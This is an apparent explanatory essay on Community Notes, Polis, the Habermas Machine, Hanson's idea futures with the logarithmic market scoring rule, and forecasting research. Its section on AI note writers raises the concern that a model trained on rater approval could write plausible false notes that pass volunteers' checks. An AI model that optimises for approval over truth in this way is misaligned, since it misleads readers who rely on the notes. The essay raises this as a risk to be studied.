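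AI took over much of the writing within a year. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) reports that eight AI accounts contributed about 10% of notes in November 2025. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible to the public in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that in June, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown but took up only 22% of volunteers' ratings. It uses fewer ratings partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since September 2025.

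In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes helpful more often, although the gap was smallest on the right. But X showed 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could not start until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and attracted fewer ratings, and the penalty on large numbers keeps a note's score low until it has enough ratings. Among volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

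None of these figures measures whether the AI's notes are true. Engineers trained one of the two models in X's AI note writer on notes that volunteers had found helpful, so it has learned to write what raters approve of. In the persuasion experiments with AI, people were poor at noticing false claims, and a volunteer who spends only a few seconds on a note may do no better. An AI that can write plausible, neutral-sounding notes acceptable to both sides could get false ones past a filter designed to stop partisan humans.

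Other companies have copied the idea. YouTube began a pilot in June 2024, according to ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. Meta launched its version in the spring of 2025, using X's open-source algorithm, and ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. TikTok introduced a version called Footnotes but kept its fact-checkers. Truong and colleagues report that Meta, like X, published few of the notes submitted, only about 6% by the summer of 2025.

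Meta later asked its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its content decisions, whether to use notes in other countries. The board answered in March 2026, in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, that notes could improve discussion if Meta provided enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. But it saw serious risks in repressive countries, during some elections and in conflicts. Tech Policy Press reported that the board also doubted that the design was suitable as a platform's main defence against misinformation.

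### Polis and its use in Taiwan

Community Notes deals with claims about particular posts, while Polis, a website for public consultations, uses a similar idea to find policies that opposing groups can both support. Participants write short statements, such as "Drivers should carry insurance for their passengers", and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They can't reply to one another, so they have nothing to gain by starting a quarrel.

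The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, then groups people who vote alike. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how it identifies statements that are much more popular inside a group than outside it. These statements show everyone what the groups disagree about. The software also looks for "group-informed consensus", meaning statements that are likely to win approval in every group.

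Polis scores this consensus by multiplying the approval rates of the groups. Imagine a group of 900 people and another of 100. A statement that 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one support has 83% approval overall, while a statement with 70% support in each group has only 70%. Multiplying reverses the order, because 0.9 × 0.2 is 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. (The real formula includes a small adjustment for groups in which few people have voted.)

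Taiwanese volunteers made Polis famous through vTaiwan, a consultation process that brings together citizens, officials and businesses. According to *Conversation Networks* (2025), participants first hold discussions that help them produce good statements, then vote on the statements in Polis, and then meet again to turn those with broad support into practical recommendations. In a consultation on AI regulation described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), Polis identified five opinion groups, and the organisers used the results to guide an in-person workshop.

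The best-known consultation, in 2015, was about Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on several points, including insurance, and the government used those points in its rules for ride-hailing. According to vTaiwan's own website, its consultations had covered 26 national issues by early 2018, and more than 80% had led to decisive government action.

That record would be impressive, but it is hard to interpret. The organisers decided what counted as decisive, and the government had no obligation to follow the results. Each consultation also needed a willing ministry, which favoured subjects on which officials already wanted to act. Nobody knows how many of the same decisions the government would have made after an ordinary consultation. Still, Taiwan is one of the few cases in which a national government repeatedly used a bridging tool in making policy.

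Moderators also influence the outcome more than the voting suggests. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the moderation flag in Polis excluded about half of all statements in data from vTaiwan and Austria's citizens' assembly on climate. Some of the excluded statements were off-topic or offensive, and others had received no votes.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can find agreement only on statements that someone has written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built an AI mediator that writes new ones. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who studied how free discussion can make collective decisions legitimate.

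Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a public policy question. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that might represent the whole group. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts (*Democratic AI is Possible*, 2024). The system combines the predicted rankings, much like ranked ballots in an election, and shows the group the winner. Members write criticisms of it, which the system uses to produce a revised statement in the same way.

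The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators a little over 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). The margin was modest, and the human mediators were members of the public, not professionals. Tessler and colleagues thought the real advantage was the chance to run fair discussions quickly and with many people.

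Group members were also less divided after the discussion than before it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the drafts it revised after the criticisms gave minorities more than their share. People who worry that majorities ignore minorities may welcome this, but it might also encourage participants to criticize the drafts more forcefully in the second round.

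Critics have concentrated on the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so training a machine to maximise agreement is based on a misunderstanding of him. Palomo Hernández objects that designers make political choices when they decide what the system should optimise and how it should combine opinions. A practical problem is that the machine doesn't give participants any new information, so if everybody in the group has the same facts wrong, they can produce a well-written statement that repeats the error. Some people may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes research in which certain groups were much less willing to accept AI mediation.

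### Agreement is not the same as truth

All these methods reward agreement, which makes sense when people have to settle on a policy they can live with. But on factual questions, opponents can agree on a claim that is false, or one that is true but too bland to matter.

The notes appear to be more accurate than this objection would suggest. Allen and colleagues (2024), whose results Miller and colleagues cite, examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Few subjects divide Americans more, so this was a hard test. The notes are probably this accurate because the two sides have different prejudices and each is eager to catch the other's mistakes, so when one side likes a false note, the other will usually object. In October 2025, for example, someone drafted a note wrongly claiming that MSNBC's video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. CJR reported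 that volunteers never approved the note, although screenshots of the draft spread anyway and Senator Ted Cruz posted about it.

However, Allen and colleagues studied notes on only one subject, before AI systems began writing notes. Their figure also covers only notes that raters approved. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that X never showed the note to ordinary users in 74% of these cases. Readers can therefore put a good deal of trust in a note that appears, but they can infer almost nothing about a post's accuracy if it has no note.

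The missing notes tend to concern the most contested subjects. *Community Notes* (2025) presents this as a weakness of bridging itself, which favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect claims that are easy to verify but politically charged. Andreou and Sirivianos calculated that X published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Notes on these contested subjects may also be worse on average, since angry people write many of them. So the system leans towards uncontroversial corrections, though perhaps not towards vague ones, because a note has to address a specific post.

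Which notes get published also depends on who counts as an opponent. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that people disagree along a second dimension as well as left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established newspapers. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division along the second dimension and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the rejected notes may have deserved it, but others may have failed because a minority distrusts official sources, whatever the evidence. Requiring agreement in both dimensions would suppress even more notes, while accepting agreement in either would let more through, including some bad ones.

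People can also block a true note on purpose. Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and had some of the raters deliberately mark down any note that deserved to be published. When about 12% of the raters did this consistently, the system published no good notes, because there were enough saboteurs to shift the consensus that is supposed to expose them. The researchers decided in advance which notes were good, and real saboteurs may be less consistent. But something similar has happened on a small scale. CJR described a conspiracy theorist known as Shadow of Ezra who asked more than 160,000 followers on Telegram to vote against a note correcting one of his posts. X had been showing the note, and about a day later it was gone.

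Errors that both sides share are the hardest to measure, since fact-checkers may share them too. Bridging would not help the neglected physics idea in Hanson's story, because almost everyone thought it was wrong. It may even put people like the graduate student who proposed it at a disadvantage. Community Notes drops volunteers whose early ratings too often differ from the eventual verdict. That verdict is based on other volunteers' opinions, not on what later turns out to be true, so someone who is right before everyone else can lose their influence on the result.

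## How idea futures turn bets into a probability

Robin Hanson designed idea futures to reward people who are right before everyone else. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) applies his criticism of expert opinion to universities, where academics earn publications, grants and tenure by impressing other insiders. Reviewers risk nothing by rejecting a good idea. Hanson acknowledged that experimental fields with quick, frequent feedback often reward people who are disliked but usually right.

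One of Hanson's examples was Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Wegener died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. Hanson suspected that some of Wegener's colleagues found it plausible but thought saying so would harm their careers. With idea futures, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds that implied a 20% chance of being proved right. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave the 20% estimate in public view.

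Hanson also had a real example, Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather. Corbyn placed about 25 bets a month with a bookmaker who used odds from the official British forecasters, and over six months he won 80% of them. His winnings suggest that the odds were inaccurate, but do not establish his theory.

The journal *Social Epistemology* published a later version, *Could gambling save science* (1995). According to *Idea Futures Publications*, Hanson's own list of his work, three professors commented on it in the same issue. In the paper, Hanson also proposed an experiment in which volunteers would try to solve a murder mystery and report the answer to a patron, some through a simple version of peer review and others through a market. He admitted that the result would hardly settle the argument.

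### From a coupon to a percentage

In Hanson's design, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $1. One pays $1 if a judge finds the claim true, and the other pays $1 if the judge finds it false. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk. The buyer can keep one coupon and sell the other.

Suppose the "true" coupon trades at 40 cents. Someone who thinks the claim is 55% likely to be true values that coupon at 55 cents, so they want to buy it. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% would rather buy the "false" coupon, which costs 60 cents and which they value at 70. The price moves until the two sides want to trade equal amounts, and people read that price as the probability that the claim is true.

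Reading the price as a probability is only approximate, partly because some traders have more money than others. Economists often model cautious traders as people who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets. The price among such traders settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If one trader has $9,000 and believes 20%, and another has $1,000 and believes 70%, the price will be 25% (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70). If they swapped wealth, it would be 65%, although nobody would have learned anything about the claim. Hanson replied that rich people who bet carelessly lose their money to people who know more. That is a good answer for questions that resolve every week, but the correction is slow when questions take decades to resolve.

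Attitudes to risk also affect the price. Hanson suggested that a company developing cold fusion could bet that cold fusion is impossible, to recover some money if the science failed. It might pay more for the coupon than it is worth on average, as people do for insurance. He expected this to distort the price only slightly unless traders' stakes came close to their total wealth.

Fees matter most for unlikely events. If a claim with a 1% chance of being true trades at 3 cents, and each trade costs 2 cents in fees, someone who sells the coupon receives 3 cents, pays out 1 cent on average and loses the other 2 in fees. Nobody can profit by correcting the price, even though it is three times too high.

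### A laboratory that bets on its own results

Hanson wanted these markets to fund research as well as measure opinion, and he explained how with a story about the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle. A foundation wants to know the mass but doesn't know which scientists or methods to support, so it spends millions subsidising bets on the answer. The market price implies a 5% chance that the mass is above 0.1 electronvolts. A company called Gung Ho Labs calculates that two researchers could find out in three years for about $300,000.

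The laboratory does the experiment and keeps the result secret. By then the market price implies a 4% chance of a high mass, but the experiment implies at most 0.1%. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, which pushes the price down to 2.5%, then publishes its data and tries to convince everyone else. After a few months the price has fallen to 0.7%, and the laboratory begins to sell. It earns $400,000, which covers the research and leaves $100,000.

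The plan needs much more money than the research does. Coupons against a high mass would have cost the laboratory about 96.8 cents on average, and it could sell them for at most 99.3 cents. Since each coupon would earn only about 2.5 cents, the laboratory would need about 16 million of them, costing around $15 million. It would need far less capital if its result were surprising, because coupons on a high mass cost only 4 cents and could have risen towards a dollar. This fits Hanson's view that people should gain little by confirming what everyone already believes, but it would make careful confirmation hard to finance.

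The foundation's subsidy also solves the problem that too few people may be willing to bet. Without it, whatever the laboratory wins must come from other traders, and sensible traders should be suspicious of anyone eager to bet against them. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that rational people who care only about money should not bet with one another once they have insured themselves against their risks. Many people bet anyway, out of overconfidence or to show off their expertise, but a foundation can't count on enough of them being interested in neutrinos.

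On his web page about idea futures, Hanson calls the subsidy an "information prize". It goes to whoever first supplies information on a question, whereas an ordinary prize goes to the first person to accomplish some task. The funder chooses the question and leaves the choice of researchers and methods to the bettors. In 1990 Hanson discussed a weakness of idea futures, which is that a discovery may not clearly favour either side of any existing bet. The discoverer might then keep quiet and wait, although Hanson noted that academics do the same with results they can't turn into a paper.

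### The market maker's formula

A subsidy works only if it reaches people who improve the price. Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. His article in *Extropy* contained a simple version. His later version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, builds on a method of paying a single forecaster to be honest.

The forecaster states a probability for each outcome and receives a fixed fee plus *b × ln(r)*, where *r* is the probability given to the outcome that happened, *ln* is the natural logarithm, and *b* sets the size of the stakes. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the forecaster loses part of the fee, and loses more if they gave the true outcome a lower probability.

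If *b* = 100 and a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, reporting 80% costs the forecaster $50.0 on average, less than any other report would. Reporting 60% would cost $59.2, and reporting 95% would cost $64.0 because the forecaster would pay heavily in the one case in five where the event doesn't happen.

Hanson then let forecasters take turns. Anyone can replace the current forecast, and is paid the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The scores in between cancel out when the payments are added up, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the first and last forecasts' scores.

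Traders need not know any of this, because the program can present the same arrangement as a sale of coupons. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the formula for the total that traders have paid, apart from a constant:

*C = b × ln[exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₘ/b)]*

There are *m* possible outcomes, and *qᵢ* is the number of coupons sold on outcome *i*. Someone who buys coupons pays the resulting increase in *C*. For a tiny purchase on outcome *i*, the price per coupon is *exp(qᵢ/b)* divided by the sum in the square brackets, so the prices always add to 1.

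With *b* = 100, two outcomes and no sales yet, both prices are 50%. To raise the first to 80%, a trader must raise *exp(q₁/100)* to 4, because the other term stays at 1. That means buying 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, coupons. They cost 100 × (ln 5 − ln 2), or $91.6, an average of about 66 cents each. If the claim is true, the trader collects $138.6, for a profit of $47.0.

Suppose a second trader thinks 80% is too high and moves the price down to 60%. The table shows what everyone gains or loses.

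| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| First trader (50% to 80%) | +$47.0 | −$91.6 |
| Second trader (80% to 60%) | −$28.8 | +$69.3 |
| Sponsor | −$18.2 | +$22.3 |

The sponsor gains or loses the same amount as if one person had moved the price from 50% to 60%. If the claim is true, the sponsor has paid for a modest improvement in the forecast. If it is false, the sponsor makes money because the traders made the forecast worse.

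The sponsor can lose at most *b × ln(m)*, or $69.3 here. The loss approaches this limit if traders keep buying coupons on the true outcome until its price is almost 100%. The other term in the formula is then negligible, so *C* almost equals *q₁*. Because *C* started at 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, the traders have paid about $69.3 less than they will collect. With ten outcomes, the limit would be $230.3.

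These limits apply only if all outcomes start with equal probabilities. If the sponsor starts a two-outcome market at 5%, as in the neutrino story, and the unlikely outcome happens, the loss can reach 100 × ln 20, or $299.6. But if 5% is a fair starting estimate, the sponsor's expected loss is at most $19.9, which is lower than if the market had started at equal probabilities.

Chen and Pennock call choosing *b* "more art than science". With *b* = 10, anyone could move the price from 50% to 80% for $9.16. With *b* = 10,000, a well-informed person with $100 could raise it only from 50% to 50.5%, and the sponsor would risk almost $7,000. Some designers have therefore made *b* grow as people trade, in effect charging a small fee to pay for the increase.

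*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that the logarithmic version has another advantage. If someone bets that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday, the estimated chance of rain on Monday doesn't change. No other rule of this kind has that property when there are more than two possible outcomes. Specialists can therefore change the estimates they understand without disturbing the rest. Covering every combination of several events costs the sponsor no more in subsidy than covering each event separately, but the number of combinations can make the computation unmanageable. For example, a race between ten horses has more than 3.6 million possible finishing orders.

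### The objections Hanson expected

Hanson spent most of the 1990 paper answering more than thirty objections. The market maker deals with thin trading by letting a single informed person trade with it instead of waiting for a partner. Hanson argued that even $100 in bets would create a visible estimate and some reason to be honest.

Many disputed claims are too vague to judge. Hanson suggested paying a claim's author a royalty each time someone trades on it, so that authors would compete to write clear claims. A market could also include a third outcome, "too vague to judge". These measures encourage precision, but a precise claim may no longer match what people wanted to know. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, reports that traders have a word for someone who predicts events correctly but loses the bet on a technicality in the rules.

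Judges might be biased or take bribes. Hanson's main answer was competition between judges. Several organisations could judge the same claim, and traders would avoid those they distrusted. If coupons on one claim had different prices depending on the judge, everyone would see which judges traders suspected of bias. Judges could also be required to bet part of their fee that a later, better-funded panel would agree with them.

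Careful judges are expensive, and a small market can't pay for them directly. Suppose a market holds $10 and a judge charges $5 but may take at most 10% of the market's money. Hanson proposed an "audit lottery", in which the market bets its $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, 10% is enough to pay the judge, and the remaining coupons are worth more. If it loses, all the coupons become worthless and nobody needs a verdict. Traders who dislike the gamble can sell before the judging date. Hanson hoped that most would, and that the prospect of a verdict would be enough to keep prices accurate.

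Policymakers worried most about manipulation, since someone may pay to change a price that officials act on. In another of Hanson's stories, a food company wants to hide evidence that peanut butter is deadly. It can bet heavily that peanut butter is safe, but its employees know it is bluffing and can bet anonymously against it.

Suppose the market maker uses *b* = 100, an event's true chance is 20%, and a manipulator raises the price from 20% to 50%. The manipulator will lose about $19.30 on average, and whoever moves the price back will gain the same amount. If the manipulator tries again, informed traders can profit again. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show that manipulation can make prices more accurate. Manipulators lose money to informed traders, so becoming informed is more profitable and traders put more effort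 into it. In the model, other traders are uncertain what price the manipulator wants. They adjust for the target they expect, so the average target has no effect on accuracy.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that big-money manipulators would be good for markets on climate change. That depends on enough informed traders having enough money. A company might willingly lose $19.3 every day to keep a damaging figure out of the news, and if nobody else knows the truth, nobody can correct the price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence that determined, well-funded manipulators can mislead people who rely on the prices.

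Traders can also cheat by changing the outcome. Hanson gave the example of someone who bets on another person's death and then commits murder. Chen and Pennock describe a milder case, in which a programmer bets on when the company's software will be ready and can then delay it. Hanson thought this would matter less for basic questions about nature, because nobody can change the mass of a neutrino. But many public policy questions concern outcomes that some traders can influence.

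In 1990 gambling law was a greater obstacle than any of these. As far as Hanson knew, only Britain allowed people to bet on science, and its bookmakers took such bets mainly for publicity, preferring subjects like UFOs and yetis. *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future* (Bell 2002) explained that courts in the United States generally define gambling by three elements: a prize, a stake and chance. A science market clearly has the first two, so its legality would depend on whether chance or skill mostly decides who wins. The University of Iowa ran a small election market under a federal regulator's promise not to act against it, and had to limit each account to $500.

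Large real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now operate in the United States. But *Mantic Monday* complains that sports bets are so profitable that companies have little reason to work on distant or hard-to-judge questions. British bookmakers had much the same priorities in 1990.

### Questions that take decades

Suppose a claim that a judge will settle in twenty years trades at 15%, but its true probability is 10%. Someone who knows this can spend 85 cents on a coupon that pays $1 if the claim is judged false. The coupon has a 90% chance of paying out, so it is worth 90 cents on average. That is an expected gain of about 5.9% over twenty years, or 0.3% a year. In a savings account at 4%, the same 85 cents would grow to $1.86.

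So the informed person leaves the mistake alone, and even much larger mistakes could survive. At 4% interest, a dollar due in twenty years is worth about 46 cents today. The coupon against the claim is worth 41 cents, and the coupon for it less than 5 cents. Informed people would have a reason to put in new money only if the price were below about 5% or above 59%. Page and Clemen (2013) similarly concluded that traders can profit from such mistakes only if they don't much mind waiting for their money.

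*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) describes a market that implied a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. The market was on Manifold, a website where people mostly bet play money. The essay attributes the figure partly to the cost of tying up stakes for years.

Hanson had two replies to this problem. One was that traders can sell early, just as fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without expecting to hold them until they are ninety. If other people come to agree within a year that the chance is 10%, the trader can sell the 85-cent coupon for 90 cents, a gain of 5.9%. But agreement may take much longer, and Hanson noted that someone might deliberately keep the price wrong until informed traders gave up.

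His other reply was to invest the stakes. In his *Extropy* story, the bank pays 7% interest, and he also suggested that people bet with shares or a worldwide mutual fund instead of cash. If stakes earn the same 4% as savings, each winning coupon in the twenty-year example pays $2.19. The bet against the claim then earns about 4.3% a year on average, slightly more than the savings account, but the trader still has a 10% chance of losing the whole stake. Interest therefore removes the penalty for correcting the price of a long-term claim, but traders still gain little by doing so.

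The exact terms matter when the reward is so small. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that offers such contracts, pays interest at half a percentage point below the main American rate. If that rate were 4%, the same bet would earn about 3.8%, and the trader would be better off with the savings. The company also calculates interest on a position's current value. If a coupon bought at 50 cents falls to 25 cents, its owner earns interest on only 25 cents, which penalises people who are right too early. Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers whose winnings go to charity, also invests the stakes, but half the growth goes to the foundation that runs it, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

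Manifold tried lending traders part of their stakes back. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains that this is only a partial remedy because the loan is always smaller than the original stake, so some money stays tied up. For a trader who would rather have money now, a loan only reduces the disadvantage of making a fair bet, while interest can remove it.

Another proposal, from *Iterative Prediction Markets*, is to settle bets on a later forecast instead of waiting for the event. This year's coupons could pay according to next year's price, next year's according to the price a year after that, and so on until the event settles the last market. In the twenty-year example, a trader who expects next year's price to be 10% could buy at 85 cents and collect 90 cents a year later.

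This turns one twenty-year bet into a series of one-year bets, each with a worthwhile return. But if everyone expects next year's traders to repeat the mistake and put the probability at 15%, the coupon will pay only 85 cents and nobody will profit by correcting the mistake. Traders will correct a mistake only if they believe it will shrink soon. That is plausible if new evidence arrives every year, but less so if nobody will learn much until the end.

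### Bets that nobody can collect

Interest can't help with a bet on human extinction, because the winner will be dead. A coupon that pays $1 if everyone dies by 2100 is worthless to any buyer, however likely they think extinction is. The opposite coupon pays $1 if people survive. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and someone who puts it at 50% would both compare this coupon with a savings account. Both investments are useless if everyone dies, and both pay out if people survive. The two traders should therefore agree on the coupon's price relative to savings, so that price can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction.

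A milder form of the problem affects other questions about superintelligence. Hanson remarked in 1990 that hardly anyone, even among those who expected it, would bet that technology would soon make money unimportant by enriching everybody. If superintelligence would make money either useless or plentiful, a bet on its early arrival pays out when the winnings matter least. This would tend to make the price too low, while tied-up stakes can keep the price of an unlikely event too high, so someone reading the price would not know which way to correct it.

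One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030. This was in effect a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. If savings earn 2% above inflation, borrowing on these terms makes sense for someone who thinks the world's chance of surviving until 2030 is below about 65%. But the lender has to trust the borrower, so such bets are hard to trade between strangers. Requiring Yudkowsky to deposit $200 as security would have removed the benefit of receiving $100 early.

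Another approach is to pay people according to one another's answers. Chen and Pennock give human extinction as an example of a question that needs this, since nobody can check the result. In one version, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. Under certain assumptions, each person does best by answering honestly as long as everyone else does. Even then, the method can reveal only what people sincerely believe, and they may all share the same mistake.

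Markets that settle on later forecasts could also cover extinction. Payouts could depend, for instance, on the probability of extinction that a panel of experts gives in 2030, and traders could collect them unless the world ended first. But traders would then be predicting the panel's opinion, and no one could ever observe an event showing that the panel had been too optimistic.

Hanson suggested linking distant questions to nearer ones that research can settle. For nuclear war, people could bet on whether any country will use a nuclear weapon in the next five years, and most winners would probably be alive to collect. Someone would still have to estimate how likely a single use is to lead to the end of humanity, which no bet can settle.

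## How well markets, forecasters and AI systems predict

Bets that settle within a few months avoid most of these difficulties, and researchers have compared thousands of them with the outcomes. On short-term questions about politics and economics, markets and well-run groups of forecasters clearly beat guesswork, and the best AI systems now do about as well as skilled people. There is much less evidence on questions that take years to settle, and forecasters have often underestimated progress in AI.

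### Keeping score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. Suppose 60 of 200 possible events happen. Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who says 90% for 50 events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other 150, of which 15 happen, is also perfectly calibrated and much more useful.

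The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell events apart. It counts an event that happens as 1 and an event that doesn't as 0, then takes the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Here is an example with three questions:

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |
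| 60% | No | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |
| 20% | No | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.137. Lower scores are better, and anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. In the example with 200 events, the person who always says 30% scores 0.21 and the more useful forecaster scores 0.09.

Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some questions are harder than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that prediction markets on sport beat simple guessing by 0.04 points, while professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions.

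The Brier score is also poor at judging forecasts of rare disasters. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, their scores differ by only about 0.0001 when it doesn't happen. Showing which of them was right would take a huge number of such questions.

### Markets against polls

The Iowa Electronic Markets have run small real-money markets on American elections since 1988. Their main type of contract pays according to a candidate's share of the two-party vote, so a contract on a candidate who wins 53% pays 53 cents. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared prices with 964 polls from five presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the final result 74% of the time.

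That comparison makes the market look better than it is, because a poll measures how people would vote today, and early leads tend to shrink. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, used past elections to turn each poll into a forecast for election day. These forecasts were more accurate than the market, which had beaten only the unadjusted polls.

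### Betting on whether studies replicate

The closest test of Hanson's original idea began in psychology, where many published findings had failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on replications that were still under way. The organisers supplied the stakes, and the researchers traded through Hanson's logarithmic market maker. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction that the finding would replicate, the markets predicted 71% of 41 results correctly.

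Other teams repeated the exercise in economics and across the social sciences. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the four largest projects, covering 103 findings, and found that the markets correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of them. About half the findings replicated, so always predicting the same outcome would have been right about half the time.

Scientists therefore know quite a lot about which published papers in their field are unreliable. But they don't necessarily need a market to reveal it. The researchers asked participants for their own estimates before trading began, and the average answer predicted the results almost as well as the market did (the correlations with the outcomes were 0.56 for the surveys and 0.58 for the markets). The questions were unusually suitable for betting, since a new experiment would settle each one fairly soon, whereas a bet on Wegener's theory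 of continental drift would have taken decades to settle.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began the forecasting tournament that produced the evidence on intelligence and open-mindedness described earlier. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities for several hundred questions, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working. It won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

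Training helped a little. Some volunteers took an online course of less than an hour that taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. That is a good result for such a short course, although the forecasters also got regular practice and feedback, which most officials don't.

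Working in teams helped more. Tetlock and Gardner report that teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone in the first year, because members shared information and questioned one another's reasoning. At the end of each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called "superforecasters", in teams together. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, which suggests that their success was not mostly luck. Their teams beat the project's prediction markets by 15% to 30%.

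The project also improved its forecasts by combining them carefully. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then usually pushed the average away from 50%. One common formula for the last step turns an average *p* into

*pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]*

With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. This makes sense because each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. If several people with different evidence all say 70%, someone who had all of it would usually be more confident. (If they have all read the same newspaper, the adjustment just makes the group overconfident, so past results have to determine *a*.)

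In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But the team forecasts were more accurate than the market once the researchers had weighted and adjusted them, especially in the early months of long-running questions.

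The traders competed for places on a leaderboard, not for money, so a market with large stakes might have done better. The trial still weakens the case for betting itself. Much of the benefit seems to come from scoring forecasts, which an organisation can do without a market or a change in the gambling laws.

### Billions of dollars, mostly on sport

Real-money trading on prediction markets is no longer scarce. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports a combined volume of $53 billion in July 2026 on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading exchanges, up from $2 billion a year earlier. Volume fell to $47 billion in August, after the football World Cup, but recovered with the American football season. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* reports $19.46 billion for the last full week of September, about four-fifths of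 it on Kalshi.

Trading volume can be misleading, because traders can buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly, perhaps hoping for a reward for active users. Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading up to then was of this kind.

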